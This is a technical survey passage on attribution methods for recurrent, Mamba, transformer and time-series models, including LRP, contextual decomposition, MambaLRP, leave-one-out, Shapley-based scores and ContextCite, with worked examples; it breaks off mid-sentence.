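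In long texts, scores for thousands of individual tokens are hard to read. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) splits a model's written reasoning into segments, sums the absolute integrated gradients in each, and divides the sum by the square root of the segment's length. This reduces the advantage of long segments but doesn't remove it. If every token scores 0.01, a segment of 100 tokens gets 0.1 and one of 25 tokens gets 0.05. A second measure shows whether a segment's tokens mostly push the answer in the same direction. The paper keeps negative scores because a wrong attempt may be a necessary step towards the right answer.

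Another method, Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), uses gradients only inside the attention layers. It weights each stored value vector by the gradient of the chosen logit and by how well the token's key matches the query. In a hybrid model, this score would miss any influence that reaches the prediction only through the recurrent layers. Differentiating the output with respect to the input embeddings includes influence through both the attention and recurrent layers.

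## Splitting a prediction into contributions from each input

Decomposition methods use the model's own equations to divide its output score, such as a logit of 4.8, among the inputs. They require the contributions to add up to that score. The scores from gradient times input usually don't add up to the output.

The best-known of these methods is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for feed-forward networks. It assigns the whole output score to the output unit as relevance, then works backwards one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. The total relevance stays the same at each step. This property, called conservation, lets us read an input's relevance as its share of the score.

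### Relevance propagation in an LSTM

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended LRP to LSTMs, which combine numbers in two ways, by weighted sums and by products. For a weighted sum $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$, LRP divides the relevance $R_k$ in proportion to what each unit added to the sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

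If two units add 4 and −1 to a sum of 3, and the sum has a relevance of 6, the units receive relevances of 8 and −2. The small number $\epsilon$ limits the scores when large contributions nearly cancel. Without it, contributions of 5 and −4.9 would split a relevance of 1 into 50 and −49. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 halves both scores, but half of the relevance is then lost. The bias $b_k$ also receives a share that isn't passed back to the inputs, so the input scores add up only approximately to the output's relevance. Relevance passes through functions like tanh unchanged. A word's score is the sum of the relevances of its embedding's entries.

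Products are harder. When a forget gate of 0.25 multiplies a cell value of −0.8, no part of the resulting −0.2 belongs to one factor alone. Arras and colleagues give all the relevance $R_p$ of the product to the signal, meaning the factor that isn't a gate:

$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_p$$

They argue that the gate has already had its effect by shrinking the product, which reduces the product's share of the next weighted sum. In the earlier example with inputs 2, 1 and 3, this rule gives shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 3, the same as when the gates are held fixed. Over a long text, a word's share shrinks with the product of the later forget gates, just as its gradient does.

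Earlier words can still get credit for changing the effect of later ones. The candidate content $g_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$, so some relevance flows from a word to the words before it. Arras and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a bidirectional LSTM. When they explained the class "very negative", "not" and "n't" had positive relevance before words like "worth" or "funny", and negative relevance before "waste" or "horrible". The scores also helped explain mistakes. When the network misclassified "it never fails to engage us", "fails" had strongly negative relevance for the correct class, "very positive", which suggests that "never" didn't do enough to reverse its effect.

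### How much credit a gate should get

Under this rule, an input that acts only by opening or closing a gate gets no credit, however much it changes the prediction. In the earlier example, "The food was terrible but the view was superb", the word "but" raised the result from 0.1 to 0.7, yet LRP gives it a score of zero, with −0.2 for "terrible" and 0.9 for "superb".

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* lists three alternatives. In the table, $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the values of the gate and the signal before their activation functions.

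| Rule | Gate's share of $R_p$ | Signal's share of $R_p$ | Case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | 1 | The gate has already scaled the signal |
| Proportional | $z_g/(z_g+z_s)$ | $z_s/(z_g+z_s)$ | It copies the rule for weighted sums |
| Absolute | $\lvert z_g\rvert/(\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert)$ | $\lvert z_s\rvert/(\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert)$ | It does the same without cancellation |
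| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both factors are needed for the product |

The proportional rule treats a product as a sum and can produce huge scores. If $z_g = 2$ and $z_s = -1.9$, the gate gets 20 times the relevance of the product and the signal gets −19 times. The absolute rule avoids huge scores, but its shares have little to do with the gate's effect. A half-open gate has $z_g = 0$ and gets no relevance, while a gate with $z_g = 5$ gets 83% of it when the signal has $z_s = 1$.

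The half rule has a better justification, because it gives the Shapley value of a product when both factors start from zero. In the worked example, where $a_2 = 1 - 0.5x_2$, it lowers the second input's score from 0.9 to 0.45, which reflects that input's role in closing the gate. The first input also gets 0.45, and the third gets 3. The remaining 0.9 goes to the constant 1 in the formula for $a_2$, which is treated like a bias.

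In an LSTM, however, the half rule can give the wrong sign. It assigns −0.1 of the −0.2 from "terrible" to the forget gate. A gate of 0.25 corresponds to $z_g \approx -1.1$. If the bias contributes 3 to this sum and "but" contributes −4.1, the rule for weighted sums gives "but" a score of about −0.37, although "but" made the prediction more positive. If "but" had closed the gate only to 0.6, $z_g$ and the score for "but" would both have been positive. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) cites earlier work suggesting that LRP performs poorly on LSTMs when gates are included in the backward pass, and sign changes like this may be one reason.

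*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* also gives a mathematical argument for the signal-takes-all rule. It approximates the relevance of the product as

$$\hat R_p = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c_p$$

with a constant $c_p$, and expands this around the nearest point where it is zero. Since $\sigma(z_g)$ is never zero, that point must have $z_s = 0$, and the nearest one leaves $z_g$ unchanged. The first-order term for the gate is then zero. The term for the signal is $\sigma(z_g)\,z_s\,c_p$, which is exact only if the signal has no tanh. At $z_s = 1$ it is 31% too large.

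This argument is partly circular. The point where the relevance is zero acts as a reference input, and the gate has the same value there as in the real run, so comparing the two can't show what the gate did. To credit "but", we would need to compare the real run with one in which the gate stayed open.

The same paper proposes LSTMs that are easier to explain. In one version, the forget gate is always one, the new content is never negative, and the gates read only the outputs of memory cells, not the current word. Words can still influence later gates through those cells, and only a version without gates removes the problem completely. These are new networks that must be trained, so they don't help explain an existing model.

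### Scoring phrases

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced, works forwards through the text. The user chooses a phrase, and the method splits both LSTM states into a part due only to that phrase and a part that involves anything else:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

At each step, the method does the following:

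1. It writes each input gate, forget gate and candidate value as a sum of contributions from the current word, the two parts of the previous hidden state, and the bias. Sigmoid and tanh aren't additive, so it adds the terms in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. For tanh with two terms, the first gets $\frac12\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$.
2. It multiplies out the products in the update of the cell state. Terms that come only from the phrase, or from the phrase and a bias, go into $\beta^c_t$. All other terms go into $\gamma^c_t$.
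3. It splits $\tanh(c_t)$ in the same way and multiplies both parts by the whole output gate. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting the output gate too didn't improve the results.

At the end, multiplying $\beta_T$ by the output matrix gives the phrase's contribution to each logit.

Suppose that in the "terrible but" example the bias alone would hold the forget gate at 1, and "but" lowers it by 0.75. The phrase "terrible" then scores −0.8, because the score leaves out the weakening caused by "but", which is outside the phrase. The phrase "terrible but" scores −0.2. The difference of 0.6 is the effect of "but", even though "but" scores zero on its own. Comparing phrases can therefore show what a gate did, if the user knows which phrases to compare.

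Murdoch and colleagues give the example "used to be my favorite" from a negative passage. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Murdoch and colleagues consider this a failure of the other methods, but "favorite" could make the prediction more negative when it follows "used to be". The other methods score the word in its context, while contextual decomposition removes the context from the score.

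REAT, the method of Du and colleagues, traces the final state back through its updates. It assumes that each update keeps a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the old state and adds something new:

$$h_t = \alpha_t\odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t$$

The score of word $t$ is the new part, reduced by everything the network forgets afterwards:

$$S(x_t) = W_c\big[\alpha_T\odot\cdots\odot\alpha_{t+1}\odot\tilde h_t\big], \qquad \tilde h_t = h_t - \alpha_t\odot h_{t-1}$$

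Here $W_c$ is the row of the output matrix for class $c$. In a GRU, $\alpha_t$ is simply the update gate. An LSTM fits the assumption only approximately, so Du and colleagues ignore the tanh between the cell state and the hidden state and use $\alpha_t = f_t o_t/o_{t-1}$. This can be greater than one when the output gate opens. For a phrase from word $q$ to word $r$, the score is

$$S(x_{q:r}) = W_c\Big[\Big(h_r - \prod_{j=q}^{r}\alpha_j\odot h_{q-1}\Big)\odot\prod_{k=r+1}^{T}\alpha_k\Big]$$

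A REAT phrase score equals the sum of the scores of the words in the phrase, because the intermediate states cancel. It is easier to read than several word scores, but it contains no new information about how the words interact.

A small model shows the difference between the two methods on "not dislike". Let the state start at zero and change as follows:

$$h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t + 8h_{t-1}x_t$$

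If "not" has the value −0.2 and "dislike" has the value −0.5, the state is −0.2 after "not" and $-0.1 - 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.2$ after "dislike". Without "not", the final state would have been −0.5.

| Method | "not" | "dislike" | "not dislike" |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

REAT credits the whole interaction to "dislike", where it happened, so "not" appears to have a slightly negative effect. Contextual decomposition assigns the interaction to neither word. The word scores, −0.1 and −0.5, add up to −0.6, but the phrase scores 0.2, so the interaction must contribute 0.8. The phrase score adds information only because it differs from the sum of the word scores.

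Word scores are still useful for finding errors. In one example from Du and colleagues, an LSTM classified a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence. REAT assigned "terribly" the largest contribution to that prediction. The researchers then checked other sentences and found that "terribly" counted against a positive prediction as consistently as "terrible" did.

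REAT also shows that scores adding up to the logit is only weak evidence that they are right. When we add up its word scores, each $\alpha_t\odot h_{t-1}$ cancels against the score of the word before, so the total is exactly the logit for any values of $\alpha_t$. This includes $\alpha_t = 1$, which ignores forgetting completely.

### MambaLRP

To make relevance add up in Mamba, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues start from gradient times input, which conserves relevance when all the operations are linear and have no biases. They find three places in Mamba where the total relevance changes.

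The SiLU activation function multiplies its input by a sigmoid, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = 2$, the output is 1.76, but the gradient times the input is 2.18, because the gradient also includes the change in $\sigma(x)$. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, so the product equals the output, 1.76.

**The state update.** The input-dependent coefficients $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ add another term to the gradient. MambaLRP treats all three as constants:

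$$h_t = [A_t]_{\text{const}}\,h_{t-1} + [B_t]_{\text{const}}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = [C_t]_{\text{const}}\,h_t$$

The layer is now linear in $x_t$, so each token's contribution is the part of what it added to the state that remains at the readout. This is another form of the signal-takes-all rule.

**The output gate.** Each Mamba block multiplies the output of the state-space layer, $z_A$, by a second branch, $z_B = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Linear}(x))$. After the first two changes, both branches are linear in the input, so their product is quadratic. Gradient times input then gives twice the correct total, just as $x^2$ has a gradient times input of $2x^2$. MambaLRP makes half of the product constant:

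$$y = 0.5\,z_A z_B + 0.5\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}$$

Each branch therefore gets half of the relevance. Treating $z_B$ as a constant would also conserve relevance, but there is less reason to call one branch the gate here, because SiLU isn't limited to values between 0 and 1 and $z_B$ can therefore carry content of its own.

The user wraps these quantities in an operation that blocks gradients, such as `detach()` in PyTorch, and then computes gradient times input, which takes one forward and one backward pass. The method also treats the divisor in normalisation layers, which scale a vector to a standard size, as a constant. Otherwise, gradient times input would sum to zero for such a layer, because doubling its whole input doesn't change its output.

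To test the scores, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced inputs with zeros and tracked the logit of the predicted class. They did this once starting with the most relevant inputs and once starting with the least relevant, and measured the area under each curve. They then subtracted the first area from the second, so higher values are better.

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-2.8B | Medical biographies, Mamba-2.8B | Photos, Vision Mamba |
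|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| LRP without the three changes | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

The change to the state update mattered most. On film reviews with a smaller model, the full method scored 1.978. It scored 0.577 without that change, 1.721 without the change to the output gate and 1.943 without the change to SiLU.

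Conservation doesn't fully explain the improvement, because how a rule divides the relevance can matter more than whether the total is right. When the researchers treated the output gate $z_B$ as a constant, which conserves relevance, the score was 1.577, worse than the 1.721 they got by leaving the double counting in place. On photos, the corresponding scores were 3.592 and 4.022.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used MambaLRP to find out how far back in its context a language model uses information. They ran Mamba-130M on 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens and explained each of the next ten tokens it generated. Most of the highest-ranked tokens were recent, but some came from all parts of the context. For example, when the model gave 1972 as an album's release date, earlier dates were among the relevant tokens. The positions alone don't show how much the distant tokens contributed, because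 a token can rank highly even if its contribution is small.

### Attention and hybrid models

The same choice arises in a transformer. A softmax-attention layer computes $y_t = \sum_s a_{ts}v_s$, which is a weighted sum if the attention weights are treated as constant. All the relevance then goes to the values $v_s$, and none goes to the queries and keys. Suppose the reader of the email with three hundred phone numbers asks for Anna's number. The word "Anna" in the question determines which entry the layer retrieves, but the relevance passing through this layer goes only to the entry that supplied the digits. This shows where the number came from but does little to explain why the model gave that number and not another.

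Treating $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$, the keys and the query as constants would make a Gated DeltaNet layer linear in its values too, but a token that erased an old value from the state would then get no credit for the erasure. A hybrid model needs a rule for each kind of layer, and the two rules should treat products the same way. If one rule gives all the relevance to the values and the other splits it equally, a token's score will depend partly on which kind of layer carried its information.

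Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to work for other architectures with multiplicative gates. Their rule for normalisation layers comes from 2022 work on transformers by Ali and colleagues. Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, in 2024.

### Crediting gates with a reference input

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review, let the gates and other input-dependent coefficients share the credit. Their method explains the difference between the logit for the real input and the logit for a reference input. If a product $ab$ has the factors $a^0$ and $b^0$ in the reference run, and they change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, the shares are

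$$R_a = b^0\Delta a + \tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0\Delta b + \tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

This is again the Shapley value, now measured from the reference values instead of zero. In the "terrible but" example, if the reference has an open gate and an empty cell ($a^0 = 1$ and $b^0 = 0$), the gate changes by −0.75 and the content by −0.8. The gate's share is 0.3, which goes to "but", and the content's share is −0.5, which goes to "terrible". With 0.9 for "superb", the scores add up to 0.7, and "but" has the right sign. If the reference already contained "terrible", "but" would get the full 0.6.

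MambaLIFT applies this rule to VMamba, an image model that reads the parts of a picture in four orders. Where the model multiplies three factors to write an input into its state, each factor gets a third of the three-way interaction. Kakati and Puhan compared MambaLIFT with their adaptation of MambaLRP on 1,000 images, using the same kind of test as above. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 to MambaLRP's 3.88 on the smaller model and 3.81 to 3.72 on the larger one. When they blurred the pixels, MambaLIFT had at most a slight advantage on the smaller model and no clear advantage on the larger one. The versions of VMamba they used have no output gate, so the comparison doesn't test how MambaLRP handles that part of Mamba.

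Crediting the gates also makes the scores depend on the reference. Replacing an average-colour reference with a black one hardly changed the logit difference (8.94 versus 8.93), but the two sets of pixel scores had a rank correlation of only 0.11. The method is also much slower than MambaLRP. With four references run one after another, it took 8.7 seconds per image on the smaller model, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP, although part of the difference comes from higher numerical precision.

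MambaLRP needs no reference and only one backward pass, which is a strong practical reason to use it on long inputs. But its scores are meant to add up to the logit, and on the smaller VMamba model their sum typically differed from it by 31%. Kakati and Puhan link this gap to biases and other constants that absorb some of the relevance. These constants cancel in MambaLIFT, so its sums are exact.

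An exact total doesn't show that the individual contributions are right. Kakati and Puhan changed how MambaLIFT carries relevance from one state to the previous one, using the reference run's coefficients instead of the midpoint between the two runs. The total stayed exact, but the new scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the original ones. The total also stayed exact when they deliberately added an error to the SiLU code.

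The shares were also poor predictors of what happens when part of the computation changes. On 250 images, MambaLIFT attributed an average of 30% of the logit difference to information carried in the state from earlier steps. When Kakati and Puhan replaced that information with its reference value throughout the network, the logit rose by 29% of the difference instead of falling. For the input-dependent coefficients in single blocks, the correlation between relevance and the effect of such a replacement was −0.09. Some disagreement is normal, because a replacement changes one factor while the others keep their real values, whereas a share divides up the interactions between factors. Finding out what would happen without an input requires removing it and running the model again.

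## Removing or replacing earlier inputs

Leave-one-out removes one unit of the input at a time, such as a word, a sentence or a sensor reading, and runs the model again. For a language model that has written a response $R$ from a context $C$, the score of sentence $s_i$ is the drop in the log-probability of that response:

$$\log p(R\mid C) - \log p(R\mid C\text{ without }s_i)$$

The response stays fixed throughout.

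Leave-one-out uses only the model's output scores, so it works the same way for an LSTM, a transformer or a hybrid. It takes one run for each unit removed plus one for the full input, so a context of 98 sentences takes 99 runs. Reusing earlier results saves some computation, because removing the fiftieth sentence doesn't change what the model computed for the first 49.

Removing inputs one at a time can miss the influence of redundant inputs. Suppose the first line of an email says a meeting is on Tuesday, and the last line repeats it. A model answers "Tuesday" with probability 0.98 if it reads at least one of these lines, and 0.14 if it reads neither. Removing either line alone doesn't change the probability, so both lines score zero even though the answer depends on them. Removing both together would reveal this, but an email with 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs to test, and if a third line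 also gave the day, removing any one pair would still leave the probability unchanged.

Removing an input can also produce a sequence unlike anything the model saw in training. Suppose a model forecasts the next hour's temperature by continuing the latest trend, $2x_3 - x_2$. After readings of 20, 21 and 22 degrees, it forecasts 23. With the second reading set to zero, it forecasts 44, so that reading scores −21. Most of this score comes from the artificial jump from 0 to 22. With a plausible replacement of 20, the forecast is 24 and the score is only −1. Similarly, in text, deleting "Anna is a surgeon" before "She operates on Mondays" leaves "she" with no one to refer to, so the score partly measures the effect of broken text.

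### Drawing plausible replacements

For time series, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, draw replacements from a generator, a second model that learns from the data how the next readings depend on the past ones. Their score, called FIT, measures how much of the latest change in a prediction a reading can explain by itself. For a set of readings $S$ at time $t$, it is

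$$I(x_S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\big)$$

Here $X_{0:t}$ is the series up to time $t$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the series with and without the newest time step, and compute the first term, the total change in the prediction.
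2. Keep the readings in $S$, and draw the other readings of that time step from the generator, given the past and the readings kept.
3. Run the model on $L$ such draws and average its predictions.
4. Subtract the part of the change that this average leaves unexplained.

Suppose the newest readings raise a patient's predicted risk from 0.2 to 0.8, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.83. If the heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 0.7, the unexplained part is 0.03 and the heart rate scores 0.81. If the temperature alone would have left the risk at 0.2, it scores zero. A reading that alone would have lowered the risk to 0.1 scores −0.53, because it moves the prediction away from the final 0.8.

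Unlike leave-one-out, FIT keeps the reading it scores and replaces the others from the same time step. Two sensors that report the same pressure can therefore both score highly, because each explains the change in the prediction without the other. An alarm that requires both high pressure and high temperature causes the opposite problem. Both readings can score low, because neither explains much alone.

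Scoring $D$ features separately at $T$ time steps, with $L$ draws each, takes $DTL$ model runs, plus the ordinary predictions and the training of the generator. For 32 features, 48 hourly time steps and ten draws each, $DTL$ is 15,360.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated data in which a hidden state determines which feature drives the label. They measured how often each method ranked an important reading above an unimportant one, where guessing would give 0.5. FIT scored 0.80, and no other method exceeded 0.57. But their answer key marked a feature as important only when the hidden state changed, although the label depended on that feature at every step, which favours methods like FIT that measure changes in the prediction. On simpler data, where a spike in one feature switches the label, replacing readings with random values of the same feature identified the spikes more precisely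 than FIT, scoring 0.93 against 0.87 out of a possible 1.

FIT scores each reading only by its effect on the prediction at the same time step, so a drug given at hour 10 gets no credit if it lowers the predicted risk only from hour 14 onwards. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* explains that a later method, WinIT, measures delayed effects. It replaces a feature's readings with draws from a generator and combines the resulting changes in the predicted distribution over a window of later predictions. A ten-step window therefore requires up to ten predictions per draw. However, WinIT gives a score of zero to any reading that the generator can reconstruct exactly from the others, even if the model relied on it heavily.

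Dynamask, from 2021, doesn't score readings one at a time. It learns a mask with a value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for every reading, and mixes each reading with a smoothed version of the series, such as a moving average $\bar x_{t,i}$:

$$\tilde x_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\bar x_{t,i}$$

Training adjusts the mask to keep the prediction close to the original while leaving as few readings as possible at their real values. Each reading's final mask value is its score. Each training step takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of readings, but the method needs gradients, so it doesn't work on a model that returns only its predictions. When two readings are redundant, keeping one is enough to preserve the prediction, so training can mask out the other.

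Jang and colleagues classify FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as unsigned methods, so their scores don't show whether a reading raised or lowered the predicted risk.

### Shapley scores for readings and forecast horizons

The Shapley value, introduced earlier as an average over all orders of restoring the inputs, solves the redundancy problem by dividing credit more evenly. In the email example, each copy of "Tuesday" comes first in half of the orders, so it gets half the credit. But an exact calculation for $n$ inputs requires the model's output on all $2^n$ subsets.

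TimeSHAP (2021) estimates Shapley values for recurrent classifiers with KernelSHAP, which runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_S \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output for the subset $S$, and the coefficient $\phi_i$ is the score of input $i$. Two further conditions make the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and the empty input. Each sampled subset requires one run of the model. According to Zhao and colleagues, TimeSHAP can score whole features, whole time steps or single readings, and it prunes the sequence to reduce the number of units to score.

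Their own method, TempShap, gives every reading a separate score for each forecast horizon, meaning each step ahead that the model predicts. Heavy rain this morning may matter for tonight's river level and hardly at all for next week's, which a single score can't show. It divides up the negative squared error, as mentioned earlier, and does so separately for each horizon $h$:

$$v_h(S) = -\big(y_h - \hat y_h(S)\big)^2$$

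The procedure starts with every reading at its training average, restores the readings one by one in a random order, and records the change in $v_h$ after each step. It then repeats this in the reverse order and averages the two results. One run of the model forecasts all 24 hours, so scoring each horizon separately requires no extra runs.

Using each order together with its reverse removes a source of random error. If two readings interact, the one restored later gets all the credit for the interaction. Each reading comes later in one of the two orders, so averaging them gives each reading half the credit. A single pair therefore gives exact scores for a linear forecaster, whose squared error contains no interactions among more than two readings. For an LSTM trained on the weather data described earlier, one pair gave a relative error of 22%, while two unrelated orders gave 60%.

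Those data have 336 readings per forecast, so each order takes 337 runs. With the default of 32 pairs of orders, explaining one forecast takes 21,568 runs, 64 times as many as leave-one-out. The default isn't always enough, since the relative error after 32 pairs was still 36% for a transformer that forecasts exchange rates.

To test how redundancy affects credit, Zhao and colleagues created two noisy copies of the same signal. They compared each method's total credit for the pair with the effect of removing both copies. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, the total was 50% of the joint effect for leave-one-out and 104% for TempShap. At a correlation of 0.20, there was no clear difference between the methods.

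The 50% may come more from squaring the error than from one copy standing in for the other. Suppose the model averages the copies, and the signal contributes $z$ to a perfect forecast. Removing one copy causes an error of $z/2$, which is $z^2/4$ when squared. Removing both causes a squared error of $z^2$, so the two separate removals add up to half of the joint effect. If we measured the change in the forecast instead, they would add up to all of it. With a model that needs only one of the copies, like the one reading the email, each copy would still score zero.

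Shapley values don't solve the problem of implausible replacements. When Zhao and colleagues scored each feature by replacing its entire history at once, the redundant pair received 347% of its joint effect. They suggest this is partly because replacing one copy while keeping the other produces inputs so unlike the training data. The choice of replacement also affected their test on real data, which removes the highest-ranked readings and measures how much worse the forecast gets. TempShap's ranking beat leave-one-out in 26 of 27 comparisons when averages replaced the removed readings, but in only 11 when the replacements fitted the remaining readings.

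### Random removals in ContextCite

For language models, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, also remove random subsets and fit a regression. Let $v$ be a list with a 1 for each sentence that stays in the context and a 0 for each sentence removed. ContextCite runs the model on $n$ random lists, keeps the response fixed, and converts its probability $p$ into log-odds:

$$g(v) = \log\frac{p(R\mid v)}{1-p(R\mid v)}$$

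Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes them easier to fit with a straight line than probabilities. The method then chooses the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(v_i)-b-w\cdot v_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The weight of a sentence is its score. The last term, known as a LASSO penalty, pushes small weights to exactly zero.

Consider a context of four sentences and the question "When does the library close on Fridays?"

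1. The town library opens at nine.
2. On Fridays the library closes at four.
3. The building dates from 1911.
4. A café on the ground floor sells lunch.

The model has answered "At four." Suppose six random removals give these results:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "At four" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 0.12 | −2 |
| 2, 3 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 3, 4 | 0.05 | −3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.95 | 3 |
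| 4 | 0.05 | −3 |

Without the penalty, a constant of −3 and weights of 1, 5, 0 and 0 fit all six results. The weight of 5 matches the rise in log-odds from −2 to 3 when sentence 2 is added to sentences 1 and 3, and the weight of 1 matches the rise from 2 to 3 when sentence 1 is added to sentences 2 and 3. Leave-one-out would have needed only five runs for these four sentences, so ContextCite saves no runs here, but it does on long contexts in which only a few sentences matter. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

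ContextCite gives some credit to redundant sentences, because random removals sometimes remove all the other copies. Suppose the log-odds are 3 if at least one of two copies remains and −3 otherwise. Restoring one copy raises them by 6 if the other is missing and has no effect if it is present. Each case occurs half the time, so each copy gets a weight of 3. With five copies, each one matters only when the other four are missing, which happens 1 time in 16. Its weight falls to 0.375, which the penalty may reduce to zero, while its Shapley value would be 1.2. The linear model also fits the two-copy case poorly, with an error of 1.5 on every combination. Comparing its predictions with the results of a few removals it wasn't fitted to would reveal the poor fit.

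Real contexts can be highly redundant, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They gave the language model Qwen3-32B cybersecurity questions with six passages each, and used each of four attribution methods to pick the most important passage. Depending on the method, that passage alone recovered 56% to 86% of the accuracy gained from all six, but removing it lost only 5% to 25% of the gain because the other passages could largely replace it.

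### Getting leave-one-out scores from fewer runs

*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with less computation, for instance by running the removals on a smaller model. Smaller models are faster, but their scores match the original model's less closely. AttriBoT can also score large parts of the context first and then examine only the important ones in detail. However, if two paragraphs contain the same fact, both may score zero and the search may skip them.

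Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a method with a guaranteed accuracy. They turn removal into a gradual change, where a number $w_i$ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the model suppresses token $i$. Let $\phi(w)$ be the log-probability of the fixed response. Removing token $i$ completely gives

$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac12\frac{\partial^2\phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \cdots$$

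where $e_i$ has a 1 for that token and zeros elsewhere, and the derivatives are those at the full prompt. One backward pass gives the first derivative for every token. The method estimates the higher terms from random directions. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $r$ a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then entry $i$ of $Hr$, multiplied by $r_i$, equals $H_{ii}$ on average, because the other products cancel. One such calculation, called a sketch, gives an estimate for every token at once. The algorithm then removes the tokens with the most uncertain estimates and runs the model on each of those inputs directly.

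To reach an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls to the model, and this number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm using the same kind of calls can do substantially better. Their guarantee assumes that $\phi$ is stable, meaning that its higher-order terms shrink quickly:

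$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}\quad\text{for every } B>0$$

Here $T^{(r)}$ contains all the coefficients of order $r$, including those for interactions between tokens. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and $\alpha(B)$ must not grow with the length of the prompt. The error is then at most $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$. The assumption could fail if the probability of the response collapses suddenly as one token fades.

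The guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest so far. With the constants used in the proof, an $\varepsilon$ of 1/64 and a 1% chance of failure require about 50,000 sketches, so removing each token in turn takes fewer calls unless the prompt has more tokens than that. In practice, far fewer sketches may be enough. Liaw and colleagues tested the method with eight sketches per trial on Llama-3.2-1B, using a prompt of 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. They measured the effect of that passage directly and sketched the rest. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, as stability requires. They acknowledge that removing the 12 passages one at a time might have been faster.

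The sketches also need gradients and higher derivatives, so the method requires full access to the model. Liaw and colleagues suppress tokens by adjusting attention scores, so the recurrent layers of a hybrid model would need another way to remove a token gradually. Since the method estimates leave-one-out scores, two copies of the same fact would each still score close to zero.

### Models that return only text

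Leave-one-out and ContextCite need the probability of a given response, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. For a short answer, one can estimate it by asking the same question repeatedly. If a model answers "Tuesday" in 45 of 50 attempts when the input includes a certain sentence and in 20 of 50 when it doesn't, the sentence clearly matters, but 50 attempts are too few to distinguish a difference of a few percentage points from random variation. Long responses rarely recur word for word, so counting doesn't work for them.

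Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a substitute for the model on its prompts and responses. The substitute gives each prompt and response an energy $E$, which is low if they fit together. It learns to distinguish real pairs from false ones, such as part of a prompt combined with part of a response to a different prompt. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences $\tilde x$ that explain a chosen part of the response, $y_T$, by minimising

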